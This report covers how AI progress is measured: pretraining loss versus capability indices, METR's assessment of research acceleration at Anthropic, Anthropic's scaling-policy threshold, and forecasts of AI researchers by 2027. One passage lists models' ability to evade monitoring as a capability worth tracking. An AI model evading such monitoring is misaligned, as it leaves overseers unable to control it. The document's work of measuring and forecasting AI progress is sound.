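That doesn't mean AI progress became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. ECI growth sped up during those years. In August 2026, when the loss was falling quickly, Lifland and colleagues estimated that ECI was growing by 15 points a year, about the same rate as since 2024. Two reasonable measures therefore show the acceleration in different years.

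Equal drops in loss may not mean equal gains in ability, either. Part of any text is impossible to predict, so the loss can't fall to zero. If the unavoidable part were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss, and an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

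The figures may not be perfectly consistent over time. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o. If tokens become 10% longer, the loss of a model that predicts the text equally well rises from 0.90 to 0.99, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has also wondered whether the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but doesn't rule it out, because the test text is small.

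Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these examples from Kaplan's figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
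|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about equal for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the AECI. The size of that gap is disputable because the AECI has the same scale problem as ECI. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 avoids this problem because it depends only on their order. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower, so loss can rank two models wrongly. Loss therefore measures only one stage of AI research.

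Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply two companies' curves fall but not their levels. Using loss as a limit would cap pretraining and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Anthropic also raised the risk that companies held at a cap would use the time to find better training methods, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

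That last possibility matters for measurement as well as for safety. A company could spend a year at the cap making its training ten times as efficient while its published loss stayed flat. Kaplan proposes tracking several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of the curves can show that speedup, because a model's score is the same whether people or AI did the work that produced it.

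## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR assessed research speed at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and reported its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's list of what else they saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup from AI and its forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

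METR took no payment from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

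According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

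Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust. METR reports that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

### How much faster the index rose

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimates the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

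The interval leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of how to analyse the scores. Other choices give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This figure is the recent pace divided by the earlier pace, so a slower earlier pace raises it. If the index now rises by 28 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies that it used to rise by about 15, and a ratio of 1.4 implies 20. METR suggests two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the true acceleration is probably closer to 1.4. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own series is the better guide to its progress. The published evidence doesn't show which is right.

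The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released and outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. For example, if an index that rises by 14 points a year gains an extra 12 points all at once, it rises 1.9 times as fast that year, then by 14 points again the next. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule this explanation out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, the figure in an earlier Claude system card, to 1.9x.

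METR judges overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved held this view. METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, that Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on more and more of its benchmarks, and that the link between progress on these tasks and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

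### If the models improved in a different way

That last warning matters because a company can change which abilities it works on. Suppose coding used to improve by 20 points a year and judgement by 10. Coding then speeds up to 40 points a year. Judgement either carries on as before or stops improving, perhaps because the company has moved its researchers to coding. The measured acceleration depends on how much coding counts in the index:

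| Weight of coding in the index | Judgement improves as before | Judgement stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9x | 1.9x |
| 50% | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 25% | 1.4x | 0.8x |

Readers can't use an index made up mostly of coding tests to distinguish a company that has sped up from one that has given up half of its research to speed up the other half. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't recalculate the index with different weights. Anthropic could publish the acceleration separately for coding, mathematics, open-ended research and so on without revealing the tests. Readers could then apply their own weights, as economists can with the parts of a price index.

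A change of this kind could also explain the acceleration. If researchers found in 2025 that reinforcement learning produced much more progress on easily checked tasks than the same effort did on other tasks, the index would accelerate even if AI gave them no more help than before. The gains might also help future research less than the index suggests, since researchers need good judgement about which ideas to pursue as well as fast code.

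### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

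METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, so the 80% applies only to the present. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The effect METR has in mind must therefore come largely from people working faster with AI.

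Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post on the assessment, quotes one interviewed researcher as saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another said that ideas and compute still slowed them down, but code no longer did.

Estimating AI's share of the present pace is the weakest step in the assessment. METR could measure the pace itself from test scores, but AI's share depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody has observed. There is also no similar company working without AI to compare it with.

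One way to estimate the share is to start from researcher uplift and work forward. With the conversion that Greenblatt proposed for Redwood Research, and a third of progress coming from larger training runs, the estimates from earlier in 2026 give these results:

| Estimate of researcher uplift | Pace of progress it would produce | Share of a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.2x | 18% |
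| 2.5x (Kwa, from code output) | 1.4x | 44% |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) | 1.75x | 75% |

An 80% share would require an uplift of about 4.2x. That is possible, because the models have improved since those estimates, but it is at the high end of what the public evidence supports.

The alternative is to subtract every other known cause from the total. The remainder includes whatever the evaluator didn't think of or couldn't measure. METR ruled out training compute, an important possible cause, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments, which Tadepalli believes METR missed.

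Tadepalli reasons that if AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company will want to give them K times as much compute to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, research then also speeds up by a factor of K, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Barlark reports that dividing METR's 80% in those proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

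The argument assumes that each extra chip costs the company as much as the one before. But a company short of chips must take them from training or from paying customers, so it would probably increase experiment compute by less than K. For AI to receive 80% of the credit it shares with compute, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. To reach 80% this way, it would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company that thinks about compute constantly.

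METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the speedup nor the chips, so AI is responsible for the full 80%. But a regulator who wants to know what would happen if Anthropic kept its AI and stopped adding experiment compute should use the smaller share, 44%. If the total acceleration is 2x, an 80% share on a logarithmic scale means AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.74, while a 44% share means it multiplies the pace by 1.36.

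### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to certain precautions as its models become more capable. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, reaching this threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

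In early November, Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra argues that it already has. METR found that progress was about twice as fast, and judged AI to be the main reason it is still that fast.

The second condition is easier to satisfy than the first because it requires only a plausible attribution. Tadepalli's argument weakens the case for attribution to AI, since the policy counts faster compute growth as a separate explanation, but even if the argument is right, AI is still the largest single cause.

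The first condition is a closer call. METR compared recent progress with the average pace over 19 months, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. METR's finding also covers well-specified tasks, not capabilities overall. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff already reported being 1.5 times as productive with AI in August 2025, so AI had probably raised the earlier pace a little, and the acceleration would be greater compared with a period without AI's help. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't establish whether the acceleration is above or below 2. But a warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is certain, and the policy counts what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. On that reading, Cotra's conclusion is reasonable.

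In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had presented a similarly close result with more confidence, stating that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

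In its review of that report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, even though they might have crossed the warning line. The two judgements are compatible because faster research leaves less time to prepare for dangerous models but does not make the current ones dangerous. A threshold based on the pace of progress covers the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR (2026) had criticised the February risk report partly because its argument left out this possibility.

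Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing Anthropic's statements about how close it is to the threshold therefore has to check which version each one refers to.

### What a 1.7x pace requires of researchers

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, uses METR's figures to estimate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Taking 80% of a doubling gives a similar figure (2^0.8, or 1.74x), as does taking 80% of the AECI's extra growth (1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72x).

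They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. On Greenblatt's assumptions, a researcher uplift of 1.7x would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, research on better methods has to go about 2.05 times as fast. With compute unchanged, that takes a researcher uplift of 2.05^(1/0.55), or about 3.7x.

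Cotra makes a similar calculation for a full doubling of progress. Research on methods would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. If labour and compute matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or between 4x and 9x.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find, which raises the required uplift to perhaps 10x. A laboratory that works faster also uses up its easy ideas faster, so it needs an ever larger uplift just to hold its new pace. Suppose that, at the old pace, research effort had to double every year to keep progress steady. In four months at 2.5 times that pace, a laboratory uses up ten months' worth of ideas. It is then six months ahead, at a point where the same progress takes √2, or about 1.41, times as much effort. Getting that extra effort from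 labour alone means multiplying the uplift by 1.41^(1/0.55), or about 1.9. The 5.3x uplift that would have doubled progress at the start must therefore rise to about 10x.

In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 12x, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. These reports are weak support, because developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated how much AI sped them up. Correcting for the same error lowers 12x to 2.1x if the error is a fixed number of percentage points, or to 8x if it is a fixed proportion.

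The calculation also depends on experiment compute, a factor Tadepalli raised. If Anthropic increased that compute by the same factor as researcher uplift, beyond its normal growth, an uplift of 2.05x would produce a 1.7x pace, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The same acceleration could come from researchers who are almost four times as productive, or from researchers who are twice as productive and have twice as much experiment compute. METR saw data that the public can't see and that might distinguish these cases.

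### How the forecasts moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project's main forecast is for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected it soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. METR's assessment influenced them more than any other evidence.

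Lifland and colleagues used several methods, including these:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
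| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x pace in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

These methods share inputs, so the agreement between their dates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The second method relies entirely on reports by staff, which the forecasters admit may be too optimistic, and the fourth uses the same reports for its December date. The first and last depend on the recent pace of progress at Anthropic, so an error in METR's estimate of that pace would affect both.

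That estimate could be wrong by a wide margin. If the total acceleration is 1.4x and AI's share of it is 44%, AI speeds up progress by only 1.16x. If the total is 3x and the share is 80%, AI speeds it up by 2.4x.

The full model, which simulates many futures with different assumptions about how AI affects research, gives the earliest date. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of the simulations had AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more by November 2026. Keeping only the simulations that match is sensible if the model is basically sound and its settings were too cautious. However, such a poor prediction may mean that the model lacks something important. For example, if part of the acceleration was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, the simulations that reproduce it would wrongly treat that part as the result of AI's help with research,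 and as a gain that will keep compounding. The forecasters looked for why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the surprise shows that people had ignored earlier evidence, since Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.5x or more in its system card six weeks before. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

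The forecast based on automation levels depends on Anthropic's list of tasks staying comparable over time. Suppose a laboratory's work consists of 100 kinds of task, and AI does 30 of them with little help. Researchers then take up 50 new kinds that they would never have bothered to do by hand, and leave all of these to AI. The automated share rises from 30% to 53%, although people are still doing the same 70 kinds of task. Extending that trend would give a date for full automation even if AI had made no progress on any of the 70.
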